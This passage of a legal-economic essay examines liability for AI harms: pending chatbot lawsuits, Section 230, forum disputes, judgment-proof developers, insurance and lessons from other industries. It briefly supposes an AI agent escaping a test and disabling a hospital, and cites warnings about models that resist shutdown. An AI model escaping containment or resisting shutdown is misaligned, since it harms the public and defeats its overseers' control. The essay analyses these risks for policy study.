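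If the plaintiffs lose on the product question, they can still sue for negligence, but a broad free-speech defence could defeat negligence claims too. The best argument for that defence is Ramakrishnan's argument against strict liability, that a developer that had to pay for every harmful use of a true answer would make its model refuse too often. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports Joshi's argument in the Florida case that the First Amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct. *Weirum* supports her, because the court dismissed the radio station's free-speech argument in a few lines. The defence seems weakest against the main claim in Tumbler Ridge, since failing to call the police isn't speech.

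Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. Social media companies have long relied on it because their users write the posts. A chatbot generates its own sentences, and two of the law's authors have said they didn't mean it to cover those. A developer could still argue that its model only rearranges other people's writing and the user's own prompts.

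Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a chatbot's design, such as its persistent memory and humanlike manner. The same approach has worked against social media companies, even though other people write most of the content on their platforms. In November 2025 a California judge again rejected the Section 230 defence and sent three social media cases to trial (Atkins 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). Section 230 is therefore probably a smaller obstacle in the chatbot cases than duty or causation.

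### Which country's courts

Before its November motion, OpenAI had asked Corley to send the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia. It argued that the witnesses and records are there and that the province's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs" California's, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Corley scheduled a hearing on the request for December 17. OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters gives the plaintiffs a good answer. The province's own government has also sued in California, which makes it awkward for OpenAI to argue that British Columbia's interests require a trial there.

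Damages may be much lower if the cases go to Canada. In 1978 Canada's Supreme Court limited damages for pain and suffering to C$100,000, now more than C$450,000 after inflation. British Columbia generally lets bereaved relatives recover only their financial losses, so parents who lost a child might receive very little. A California court that kept the cases might still apply some Canadian law, but the families would have a chance of American damages. Judges don't usually keep a case merely because foreign law is less generous, however. After the Bhopal disaster, an American court sent the victims' suits to India.

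In another dispute, Canadian news organisations sued OpenAI in Ontario for copyright infringement, and OpenAI argued that the United States was the better place for the case. Ontario's Court of Appeal disagreed in November, as Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) explains. The two cases raise different issues, but in both OpenAI asked for the country that the plaintiffs hadn't chosen.

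### From harm to judgment

The table counts the months from the death or shooting in each case.

| Case | Harm | Suit | First notable ruling | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | February 2024 | 8 months | 15 months: suit may proceed | Settled at 22 months |
| *Raine* | April 2025 | 4 months | 10 months: grouped with other suits | Pending at 20 months |
| Florida State (Gourley) | April 2025 | 16 months | None reported | Pending at 20 months |
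| *Lyons* | August 2025 | 5 months | 8 months: no pause for the state suit | Pending at 16 months |
| Tumbler Ridge | February 2026 | 1 month | 10 months: most records public | Pending at 10 months |

Only the ruling in Garcia's case dealt with whether the plaintiff had a valid claim, and that case ended without a finding that anyone was careless. Even if a jury decided the Raines' case in 2027, an appeal could easily last into 2029.

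Developers replace models faster than these cases are resolved. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and removed it in February 2026. Those 21 months were slightly shorter than the time from Sewell Setzer's death to the settlement. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died on about February 12, 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o had coached her to stop taking her medicine. OpenAI withdrew the model the next day, but her parents didn't sue until October, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5 the month the Raines sued, and by December 2026 independent testers were examining GPT-6.2 Astra.

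A verdict about GPT-4o's flattery of its users may therefore offer little guidance on how to train models in 2029. A ruling on when a developer must call the police would stay relevant much longer, because it would apply regardless of which model the company was running. Developers may also respond long before a verdict. OpenAI changed how it works with Canadian police soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, before any court had ruled.

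Courts can move quickly when somebody is still in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But OpenAI had already suspended the account, so the order was only a small burden. Stopping the training of new models, as Florida has requested, would burden the company far more, and a judge would probably want much stronger evidence before ordering it.

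### How a biological or cyber catastrophe would differ

Several of these obstacles would shrink if a developer's own AI agent carried out a cyberattack. Suppose an agent broke out of a test and shut down a hospital. Since no criminal would be involved, the patients' families wouldn't have to argue that the developer should have controlled one. Breaking into a computer isn't speech, and Section 230 wouldn't apply. The families' main difficulties would be tracing the attack to a particular model and proving that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help them prove carelessness if courts adopted it.

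Courts might still limit a developer's duty because the harm was so widespread. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant sued the power company Consolidated Edison after he fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building during New York City's 1977 blackout. A jury in another case had found the company grossly negligent in causing the blackout, but New York's highest court held that it owed the tenant no duty in the building's common areas, because his landlord was the customer there and the court wanted to keep liability within manageable limits. A developer whose agent blacked out a city would surely cite that case. But the tenant's claim depended on a contract for electricity, and a developer whose agent attacked a power grid would have caused the harm much more directly.

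If a terrorist used a model to build a biological weapon, victims' families would face most of the obstacles in the shooting cases, and some would be harder to overcome. The possible victims would include almost everyone, so *Thompson* would be a problem unless the model had actively helped. If the terrorist had pieced the method together from information that also appears in textbooks, the developer would have stronger arguments about causation and free speech. The attacker might never be caught, and then nobody would know which chat logs to ask for. If the developer had published the model's weights, there might be no logs at all. The families would have one clear advantage over the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, because developers test their models for this danger and publish plans for managing it, and so couldn't call it unforeseeable.

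Evidence would be harder to use as well. Corley let the parties black out instructions for making weapons, which are a small part of the Tumbler Ridge records. In a bioweapon case, such instructions would be the most important evidence, and the government might classify them. The number of plaintiffs would also add delay. Eight deaths in one town have led to 41 federal suits, and after ten months the court hasn't decided which country should hear them. A pandemic would have victims in many countries, and American judges might require many of the foreign victims to sue in their own countries.

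The earlier example gave victims a 70% chance at each of four steps, or 24% overall. For a cyberattack by the developer's own agent, more suitable guesses might be 90% for tracing the harm to the model, 80% for surviving a motion to dismiss, and 70% each for proving breach and causation, or 35% overall. For a bioweapon, guesses of 30%, 50%, 60% and 40% for the same steps, in the same order, give less than 4%. A safety measure that prevented $200 million in expected harm would then save the developer about $71 million in expected damages if the harm came from the cyberattack, but only $7 million if it came from the bioweapon.

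## What happens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Even if the victims of an AI disaster were certain to win in court, they could collect only what the developer owned, plus any insurance. A company that can't pay in full for the harm it might cause is called judgment-proof. The shortfall hurts victims, and it also weakens deterrence, because a company has no financial reason to prevent losses it will never pay for. Steven Shavell analysed the economics in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

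### A $200 billion accident and a $5 billion company

An example from Ramakrishnan shows how much less care a developer might take when the harm exceeds what it can pay. Without precautions, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk that its model will cause $200 billion in harm. It can choose one of three safety programmes. A basic one costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%.

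Under strict liability, the developer would owe $200 billion after an accident but could lose only the $5 billion it has. Its expected cost is therefore the price of the programme plus the probability of an accident times $5 billion. Society's expected cost is the same, except that the probability is multiplied by $200 billion.

| Programme | Price | Risk | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
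|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer chooses the basic programme. Moving up to the advanced programme would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, but it would cost the developer another $40 million and save it only $25 million. Moving from there to the comprehensive programme would prevent another $800 million in expected harm, but it would cost a further $150 million and save the developer only $20 million.

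If A is the company's assets and L the harm, a precaution with price B that lowers the risk from P0 to P1 is worth buying when

B < (P0 − P1) × (the smaller of A and L)

At a cost of $40 million for a half-percentage-point drop in risk, the advanced programme pays for itself once the company's assets exceed $8 billion. The comprehensive programme does so once they exceed $37.5 billion. A company with $40 billion would therefore take every precaution that society wants, even though it could pay only a fifth of the damages. Liability can motivate a company that couldn't pay for the whole disaster, but the more a precaution costs for the risk it removes, the more assets the company must have at stake.

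A judgment-proof company also has little reason to care how bad a disaster would be. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. If the release that risks $5 trillion in damage is more profitable, strict liability gives the developer no reason to avoid it, since it would lose everything it has in either disaster.

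### When negligence does better

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence can work better for such a company because taking care may excuse it from paying. Suppose courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care. A developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing, even if the accident happens. If it stays with the basic programme, it expects to lose $60 million. A developer with $4 billion therefore adopts the advanced programme under negligence, whereas under strict liability it would do so only if it had more than $8 billion.

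But on these figures Hand's formula would require the comprehensive programme, since the last $150 million prevents $800 million in expected harm. If courts set the standard there, complying costs the developer $200 million, while ignoring the standard still costs only $60 million. The developer therefore goes back to the basic programme, and complying isn't the cheaper option until its assets reach $30 billion. For a company this small, courts would get more safety by setting a lower standard than Hand's formula requires.

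Even with the advanced programme, the developer's incentive depends on whether it trusts the courts. In Ramakrishnan's example, it would need to believe that adopting the programme gave it more than a 60% chance of being cleared. He thinks a modest improvement in the odds of escaping liability would be a significant incentive when the stakes are so large, but in this example a modest improvement wouldn't be enough. After a $200 billion disaster, jurors judging in hindsight might well find the developer liable despite the programme.

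The advantage also disappears if courts judge causation very accurately. Half of the accidents under the basic programme would also have happened under the advanced one. If a careless developer had to pay only for the other half, the advanced programme would again save it just $25 million.

Ramakrishnan also argues that the liability rule affects how companies make decisions. Under negligence, a general counsel can tell the chief executive that thorough testing might save the company from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, the lawyer can't say this about precautions that only reduce the harm from an accident that would bankrupt the company anyway, and Ramakrishnan expects engineers and businesspeople to pay less attention to such risks. This seems plausible, though strict liability still rewards precautions that make the accident less likely.

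These thresholds all depend on victims winning whenever the law is on their side. If victims instead have a 34% chance of winning under strict liability and 24% under negligence, as guessed earlier, the developer needs about $110 billion in assets before the comprehensive programme is worthwhile under strict liability, and $125 billion under negligence. On those guesses, negligence loses its advantage for the most expensive precautions.

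### Whether a trillion-dollar company is judgment-proof

A developer with $5 billion now looks small next to Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the shares rose more than 34% on their first day, which put the company's value at around $2 trillion.

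Anthropic also has an unusual amount of cash. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the prospectus the company had to publish for investors, which lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The share sale brought in about $79.4 billion more. Leaving aside what it has earned and spent since June, Anthropic has roughly $211 billion, enough to pay for the accident in Ramakrishnan's example.

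Anthropic could now pay for damage on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, estimated at $125 billion, but still not for a pandemic like Covid-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. In October 2025, Friedman wrote that no AI company was likely to be able to pay for damage on either scale, which was reasonable at the time.

Victims would also have to share the company's cash with other creditors. The Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, puts Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, and most of them can't be cancelled. If a disaster bankrupted the company, its cloud providers could claim for the broken contracts. American bankruptcy law generally ranks accident victims equally with other creditors who hold no collateral. If victims and providers each had valid claims of $200 billion, the victims would get about $105 billion,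 and less if lenders with collateral came first. Victims normally can't recover money that has already left the company, either. Anthropic's co-founders sold 23.65 million of their own shares in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, which at $83 each comes to almost $2 billion.

Anthropic's market value of $2 trillion is an estimate of its future profits, not a fund that victims could draw on. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but they don't have to put in more money to pay the company's debts. Market value still matters a great deal for deterrence because it is what the owners stand to lose, and Anthropic's is far above every threshold in the example.

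Much of the company's value could vanish in a disaster before any court ruled. Suppose its value fell from $2 trillion to $200 billion because customers left and the government halted its work. The owners would have lost $1.8 trillion whether or not anyone sued. They could lose only the remaining $200 billion to lawsuits, so liability would provide at most a tenth of their incentive to prevent the disaster. If the public mainly blamed a criminal who had misused the model, the business might survive nearly intact. Liability would then be a much larger part of the incentive, and the company could sell new shares to pay the damages.

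A very large disaster would still cause more harm than this company could pay for. Society should be willing to spend up to $16 billion to cut the risk of a $16 trillion pandemic by a tenth of a percentage point. A developer worth $2 trillion would spend at most $2 billion on the same reduction, even if it were certain to lose in court, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If the reduction required a delay that cost the developer $5 billion, the delay would be worthwhile for society but not for the developer's owners.

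The earlier guesses gave victims of a bioweapon less than a 4% chance of making the developer pay. At 3.6%, the most the developer would spend falls from $2 billion to $72 million. For the richest developers, the small chance of losing a lawsuit may now weaken deterrence more than their inability to pay does.

Other developers may be much closer to Ramakrishnan's example. Google and Meta have large advertising profits, but a young company might train a dangerous model with a few billion dollars from investors. OpenAI isn't expected to go public before 2027, so outsiders know less about its finances than about Anthropic's.

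### The insurance that developers have

Insurance adds little to these sums. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Dey reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* that another of the newspaper's sources put the figure significantly lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company faced. Even $300 million is 0.15% of $200 billion.

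Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at OpenAI's broker, Aon, said that insurers lacked "enough capacity" to cover companies that provide models. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that insurers also feared "nuclear verdicts", or enormous awards against young technology companies.

OpenAI therefore considered insuring itself by setting aside some of its investors' money, perhaps in a captive, which is an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive can ensure that some money is available when victims need it. But the money still comes from the developer, and no outsider with its own capital at risk has to judge how dangerous the models are. Anthropic was already using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

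Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, describes the same shortage. The company wrote that any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It might also be unable to buy some AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all, and could face large uninsured losses, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

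Companies have good reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, since investors can sue over what it leaves out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, who says long lists are common. The passage therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic tried to buy catastrophe cover and failed, though it fits what Aon said a year earlier. A plaintiff might also use the prospectus against the company. It warns investors about models that resist being shut down and criminals who use them to develop weapons, so Anthropic could hardly call either danger unforeseeable.

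Insurers have also been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review of state filings that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026. These exclusions are for commercial general liability policies, the standard cover for injuries to people outside the business. The article also reports that insurers have so far put few AI exclusions into use.

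Some specialized AI insurance policies cover only models that the customer has declared, and only when used for their declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could describe any frontier model. Cyber insurance usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage, as Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* explains.

In the earlier worm example, the developer's cyber policy might pay for the hospital's lost data but not for the patient's death. Its general liability policy would normally cover a death, unless the insurer had added a broad AI exclusion. A special AI policy might not help either, because the developer probably wouldn't have declared a model it was still testing.

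### Making developers buy insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily. With the basic programme, Ramakrishnan's developer has a 1% risk of a $200 billion accident, so an insurer that covered all the damage would have to charge at least $2 billion. The developer can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $50 million, and the policy would mostly protect other people.

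The law could require the developer to buy insurance. If the premium accurately reflected the risk, the advanced programme would cut it by $1 billion, and the comprehensive one by another $800 million. The developer would then choose the comprehensive programme, since it would be paying for the risk in advance through its premium, whether or not an accident happened.

No insurer is likely to sell a $200 billion policy. Suppose the developer had to buy $10 billion of cover, which Weil understands is about the most available. It would then have $15 billion at stake, including its own $5 billion. The advanced programme would save the developer $75 million in premiums and expected losses, for an extra $40 million. But the comprehensive programme would save only another $60 million and cost another $150 million. The developer would need $32.5 billion of cover before the comprehensive programme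 was worth buying.

The premium also has to depend on what the developer does. If an insurer covered everything and charged every developer the same premium, Ramakrishnan's developer would have no financial reason to buy even the basic programme. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect a customer, charge it more for taking risks, leave it to pay part of each loss, or refuse to cover it. They sometimes also fund research. American car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in a crash.

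There are also many examples of insurers behaving badly. Trout cites critics who found that some insurers underpriced their policies to win customers, and that others encouraged customers to hide information or meet requirements only on paper. AI insurers could easily do the same, because a few rich developers would be valuable customers, and an insurer that demanded costly precautions might lose them to one that didn't.

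Trout proposes requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. With no competitors, this insurer could demand precautions without losing customers and fund safety research without helping a rival. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with a captive insurer that covered only that developer. Trout doesn't expect this arrangement to develop without government intervention. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the question, although he says his employer didn't fund the research.

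Compulsory insurance could also correct some managers' optimism. If managers think the risk of a $10 billion loss is 0.1%, they value cover for it at $10 million. An insurer that thinks the risk is 1% will charge at least $100 million, and the developer has to pay it this year. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout adds that insurers tend to charge extra when they are unsure of a risk.

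But nobody has the accident records that an insurer would normally use to set such a price. Trout expects AI insurers to study how an accident might happen and inspect their customers, as nuclear insurers do. That would take expertise, which Anthropic's prospectus suggests insurers may lack, and access to models that developers guard closely. If insurers couldn't tell a careful developer from a careless one, compulsory cover would give victims more money without making an accident much less likely.

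Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money. This avoids the problem of pricing insurance, and a company with its own money at stake has a reason to be careful without an insurer's oversight. Trout notes that economic theory supports each approach in different cases. A minimum may work better where the company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance may work better where the company mainly controls how bad the accident would be. Developers probably affect both. A minimum of $37.5 billion would lead the developer in Ramakrishnan's example to choose the comprehensive programme, but it would also keep most small companies out.

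### The nuclear model

Nuclear power companies faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s, and Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Under the current version, the owner of a large power plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance, which private insurers provide through a pool. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's power reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor. The insurance and the owners' contributions together cover about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that, though Congress has promised to consider further compensation. After a serious accident, victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

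The arrangement makes it much more likely that victims will be paid, up to the limit, but it does little to punish the company responsible. An operator whose carelessness caused a $200 billion accident would owe about $158 million per reactor, the same rate as operators that had no part in it. That is another reason to think lawsuits contributed little to the industry's improvement after Three Mile Island.

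Trout wants to adapt the model for AI in a way that puts more pressure on developers. The developer would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Victims could sue only the developer and not, for example, a business that had used the AI. This would reduce litigation, and insurers wouldn't have to cover several companies for the same accident. Trout would require insurance and set the limit well above what a developer could pay. He thinks a limit much higher than about $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful and would only reduce how much AI they built.

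For Ramakrishnan's $5 billion developer, this would be a large increase in liability if insurers could provide the cover. But Trout was writing in 2024, and $200 billion is no longer far more than any developer could pay. Anthropic has about that much in cash and investments, and its owners have about ten times as much to lose. With a $200 billion limit, a developer worth $2 trillion would spend at most $200 million to cut the risk of a $16 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Without the limit, it would spend up to $2 billion. The limit would now have to rise with the developer's wealth to do what Trout intended.

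Weil's contrast between reactors and AI raises a deeper objection to limiting damages. A limit does little harm when regulators already know which precautions to require, but Weil wants liability to make AI developers look for precautions that nobody has found yet. A limit would weaken their reason to look for precautions against the worst disasters. He proposes punitive damages for near misses to make developers pay for the harm that a limit would exclude.

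Trout could reply that, without a limit, premiums might be too high for anyone to pay and insurers might refuse to take part. That would leave the richest developers uninsured and the poorest judgment-proof. He also presents his scheme as a supplement to regulation. The nuclear precedent supports him on that point, since Price-Anderson has always operated alongside federal licensing.

### Making rivals pay the rest

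Friedman's plan would make rival developers pay whatever the responsible developer can't, which would spread the cost without limiting it. He takes the idea from the state funds that use money from other insurers to pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

In Ramakrishnan's example, the responsible developer pays $5 billion and its rivals pay $195 billion. The developer's own incentives don't change, since it still can't lose more than $5 billion, but its rivals have a strong reason to make it safer. If the developer moved from the basic programme to the advanced one, its rivals' expected bill would fall by $975 million, so they would gain even if they paid the extra $40 million themselves. A rival responsible for 40% of the $195 billion would save $390 million, so it would gain even if it paid the full $40 million alone.

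Friedman suggests that developers might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, or insure each other, as some large American law firms already do even though they compete for clients. He would exempt such safety agreements from competition law if necessary.

The rivals would still need some power over a developer that refused to cooperate. Nuclear utilities' shared insurer required them to accept inspections, but Friedman's proposal leaves developers to work out something similar. The law might not reach foreign developers at all. If a company abroad published the weights of a dangerous model, American developers couldn't easily inspect it, and they might have to pay for any disaster the model caused if the law counted the foreign company as part of the industry.

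Under Friedman's plan, rivals would contribute only after the responsible developer had paid everything it has. This would mostly prevent developers from becoming less careful because rivals share the bill. Friedman also notes that a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes already leaves other people to bear the rest. At present those people are the victims, who can't inspect the company, whereas under his plan they would be its competitors. But he has doubts about bankrupting a developer that might be close to an important safety discovery, and he considers letting rivals start paying earlier. That would weaken the responsible developer's own reason to be careful.

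Dividing the bill is harder. Friedman suggests setting each developer's share according to its riskiness, using a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure how large a developer is, so a company that doubled its safety budget would owe the same as before, and a small but reckless one would owe very little. Inspections or test results would measure danger better, but developers would dispute them because billions of dollars would be at stake.

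The rivals' saving also depends on the victims' chance of winning in court. With a 24% chance, the advanced programme would still save the rivals $234 million, so they would pay for it. With the 3.6% chance in the bioweapon example, the programme would save them $35 million, less than it costs.

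## What liability has deterred in other industries

No frontier developer has yet had to pay for a catastrophe, so the best evidence on whether liability makes companies careful comes from other industries. Economists look for legal changes that affected some companies but not others, and compare what the two groups did next. Comparing careful companies with careless ones wouldn't isolate the effect of liability, because they differ in too many other ways.

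### Companies that don't expect to pay

A US federal law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even if they were careful. Before 1998, when a subsidiary couldn't afford a cleanup, courts in some regions made its parent company pay if the parent controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself. The ruling gave parent companies in those regions a protection that parent companies elsewhere already had.

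*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used the ruling to study the plants of 6,953 parent companies. Over the next five years, plants in the affected regions put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than comparable plants elsewhere, without producing more. They did 15% to 17% less pollution prevention in the production process, such as modifying equipment. The changes were largest at the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory of judgment-proof companies predicts.

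The plants report their own emissions, and the study covers routine waste, not accidents. The effect is also fairly small, probably because the subsidiaries were still liable and still had to obey environmental rules. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes a later study in which each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. That is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier plants may prefer more layers.

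In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to buy coverage for damage they couldn't pay for themselves. Before that, a small company could pump a well dry, go bankrupt and leave others to deal with any pollution. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based each producer's premium on its ability to pay for environmental damage and its safety record, so careless producers paid more.

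*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that small companies' environmental outcomes improved substantially after the change. These companies also produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. An earlier draft of the paper estimated that about 6% of producers left the industry immediately. Some of the improvement therefore came from careless companies leaving rather than from others becoming more careful, though the public benefits either way.

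Texas's bond requirement for oil producers is probably the best real-world test of the idea behind compulsory insurance for AI developers, and the results are encouraging. The comparison is limited, though, because Texas insurers were pricing thousands of similar wells whose owners had safety records, and most producers needed a bond of no more than $250,000. The requirement also didn't end the abandonment of wells. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports a wave of abandoned wells after 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in a single year.

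### Light aircraft and doctors

Other studies found that liability did little for safety, or even reduced it. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. Manufacturers had blamed lawsuits for the collapse of their industry, which shipped nearly 18,000 planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. In a 2012 article, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that a plane's chance of an accident fell by about 14% once it passed the age limit. Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful when they could no longer expect compensation. They made fewer night flights, for example.

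This result partly supports people who want to limit liability. The manufacturers had designed and built the exempted planes long before the exemption, and they remained liable for the first 18 years of every new plane. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the threat of lawsuits had made the designs safer. Pilots can also prevent many accidents themselves, whereas a hospital patient can do nothing about an AI worm. The result is more relevant to cases like a user deciding whether to trust a chatbot's medical advice.

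Medical malpractice is the most heavily studied area. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face more liability. Of the 20 studies that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no connection with liability and five found limited evidence of one. Many of the studies relied on modest legal changes, such as caps on damages, so they don't show what would happen if patients couldn't sue at all.

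Doctors are also a poor guide to how AI developers would behave. Insurance pays nearly all the damages, and a doctor's premium usually depends more on specialty and location than on the doctor's own record. A developer that can't buy much insurance has far more of its own money at stake. Even in medicine, some evidence suggests that liability deters harm. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in 2022 that patient safety in hospitals gradually worsened in five states after they capped damages.

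Anaesthesia is a more hopeful example. In the mid-1980s, when American anaesthesiologists were paying high malpractice premiums, their professional society began examining insurers' files on old claims. Reviewers concluded that extra monitoring equipment could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and anaesthesia became much safer. Better technology would probably have brought some of that improvement anyway. But the lawsuits had left a record of hundreds of similar accidents, and the monitoring equipment was fairly cheap.

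### DuPont's calculation

DuPont also had a cheap remedy and chose not to use it. For decades the company made Teflon with PFOA, a toxic chemical that doesn't break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In 1984 it learned that PFOA from its plant in West Virginia had reached the local drinking water. Its executives could have stopped using the chemical or paid to reduce the emissions, but they carried on and more than doubled production.

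Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents uncovered in later lawsuits to calculate what each choice was worth to DuPont. An incinerator for the waste would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total of $18.8 million in 1984 dollars. They estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million in harm, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people most exposed. Society would have gained nearly $20 for every dollar DuPont spent on the incinerator.

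DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion. About $474 million of this came in 2005, for a class action, a health study, medical monitoring and a federal penalty. Another $671 million came in 2017, when the company settled about 3,500 lawsuits. But a company deciding in 1984 would discount payments so far in the future. At 9.8% a year, the interest rate on short-term government debt at the time, everything DuPont later paid was worth only about $100 million. If p was its chance of being caught and having to pay, the incinerator made financial sense when

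$18.8 million < p × $100 million

so only if p was above about 19%.

Without the delay, the same inflation-adjusted bill would have been roughly $540 million in 1984 dollars, and the incinerator would have been worth building if the chance of having to pay the bill was above 3.5%.

No document records what chance the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19%, because DuPont had to pay so much only after several unlikely events. A farming family whose cattle had died beside a DuPont landfill found an expert lawyer through a family connection. A DuPont lawyer had written unusually frank emails. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. The plaintiffs then used settlement money to attract about 65,000 people to a health study, which helped prove that PFOA caused disease. If four such events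 were independent and each had a 50% chance, all four would happen only about 6% of the time.

This probably makes DuPont's bad luck look more unusual than it was. Almost any sequence of events looks unlikely afterwards, and another lawyer or another piece of evidence might have led to a similar result. The break-even figure is also uncertain, because the $18.8 million is roughly what the incinerator would cost if it ran forever. If it had run only until 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, it would have cost about $15 million and been worth building at any chance above 15%. One company's story can't show how common such decisions are, but DuPont was rich and proud of its reputation, so it should have been easier to deter than most.

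The documents also show that DuPont avoided learning about risks because of lawsuits. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study PFOA further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." A company lawyer held workshops on what employees shouldn't write down. Ramakrishnan fears that liability will likewise discourage AI developers from investigating risks, and DuPont's conduct is better evidence for his argument than economic theory alone. Other chemical companies had also kept quiet. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency let them report overlooked risks without facing the full penalties. They sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

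A cyberattack that shut down hospitals would be obvious at once, so its victims wouldn't wait decades to discover what had hurt them. But AI investors may expect much higher returns than DuPont's did. At a 20% annual return, a 13-year delay cuts the present value of a payment by more than a factor of ten.

### What the states got from Meta

The states' case against Meta is the closest recent parallel to the chatbot suits, because it also involved software design and young people's mental health. In October 2023, two years after a former employee leaked Meta's research on how Instagram affected teenagers, 42 attorneys general sued. Their main claims were that Meta had deliberately made its platforms addictive to children and had told the public they were safe (Roanoke Star, *Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta*, 2023). Meta denied this and settled in August 2026,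 in the second week of a federal trial and 34 months after the states sued.

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B in landmark child safety* (2026). Meta put the figure at about $18 billion. De Andres and Alacaci (2026) report in *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction* that $5.3 billion of that depends on TikTok and YouTube taking similar steps.

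The payments are spread over ten years, so Meta will pay at most about $1.7 billion a year. That is about ten days' profit at the rate of its most recent quarter, when it made around $16 billion. In NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom called the total "not exactly pocket change, but it's hardly a body blow."

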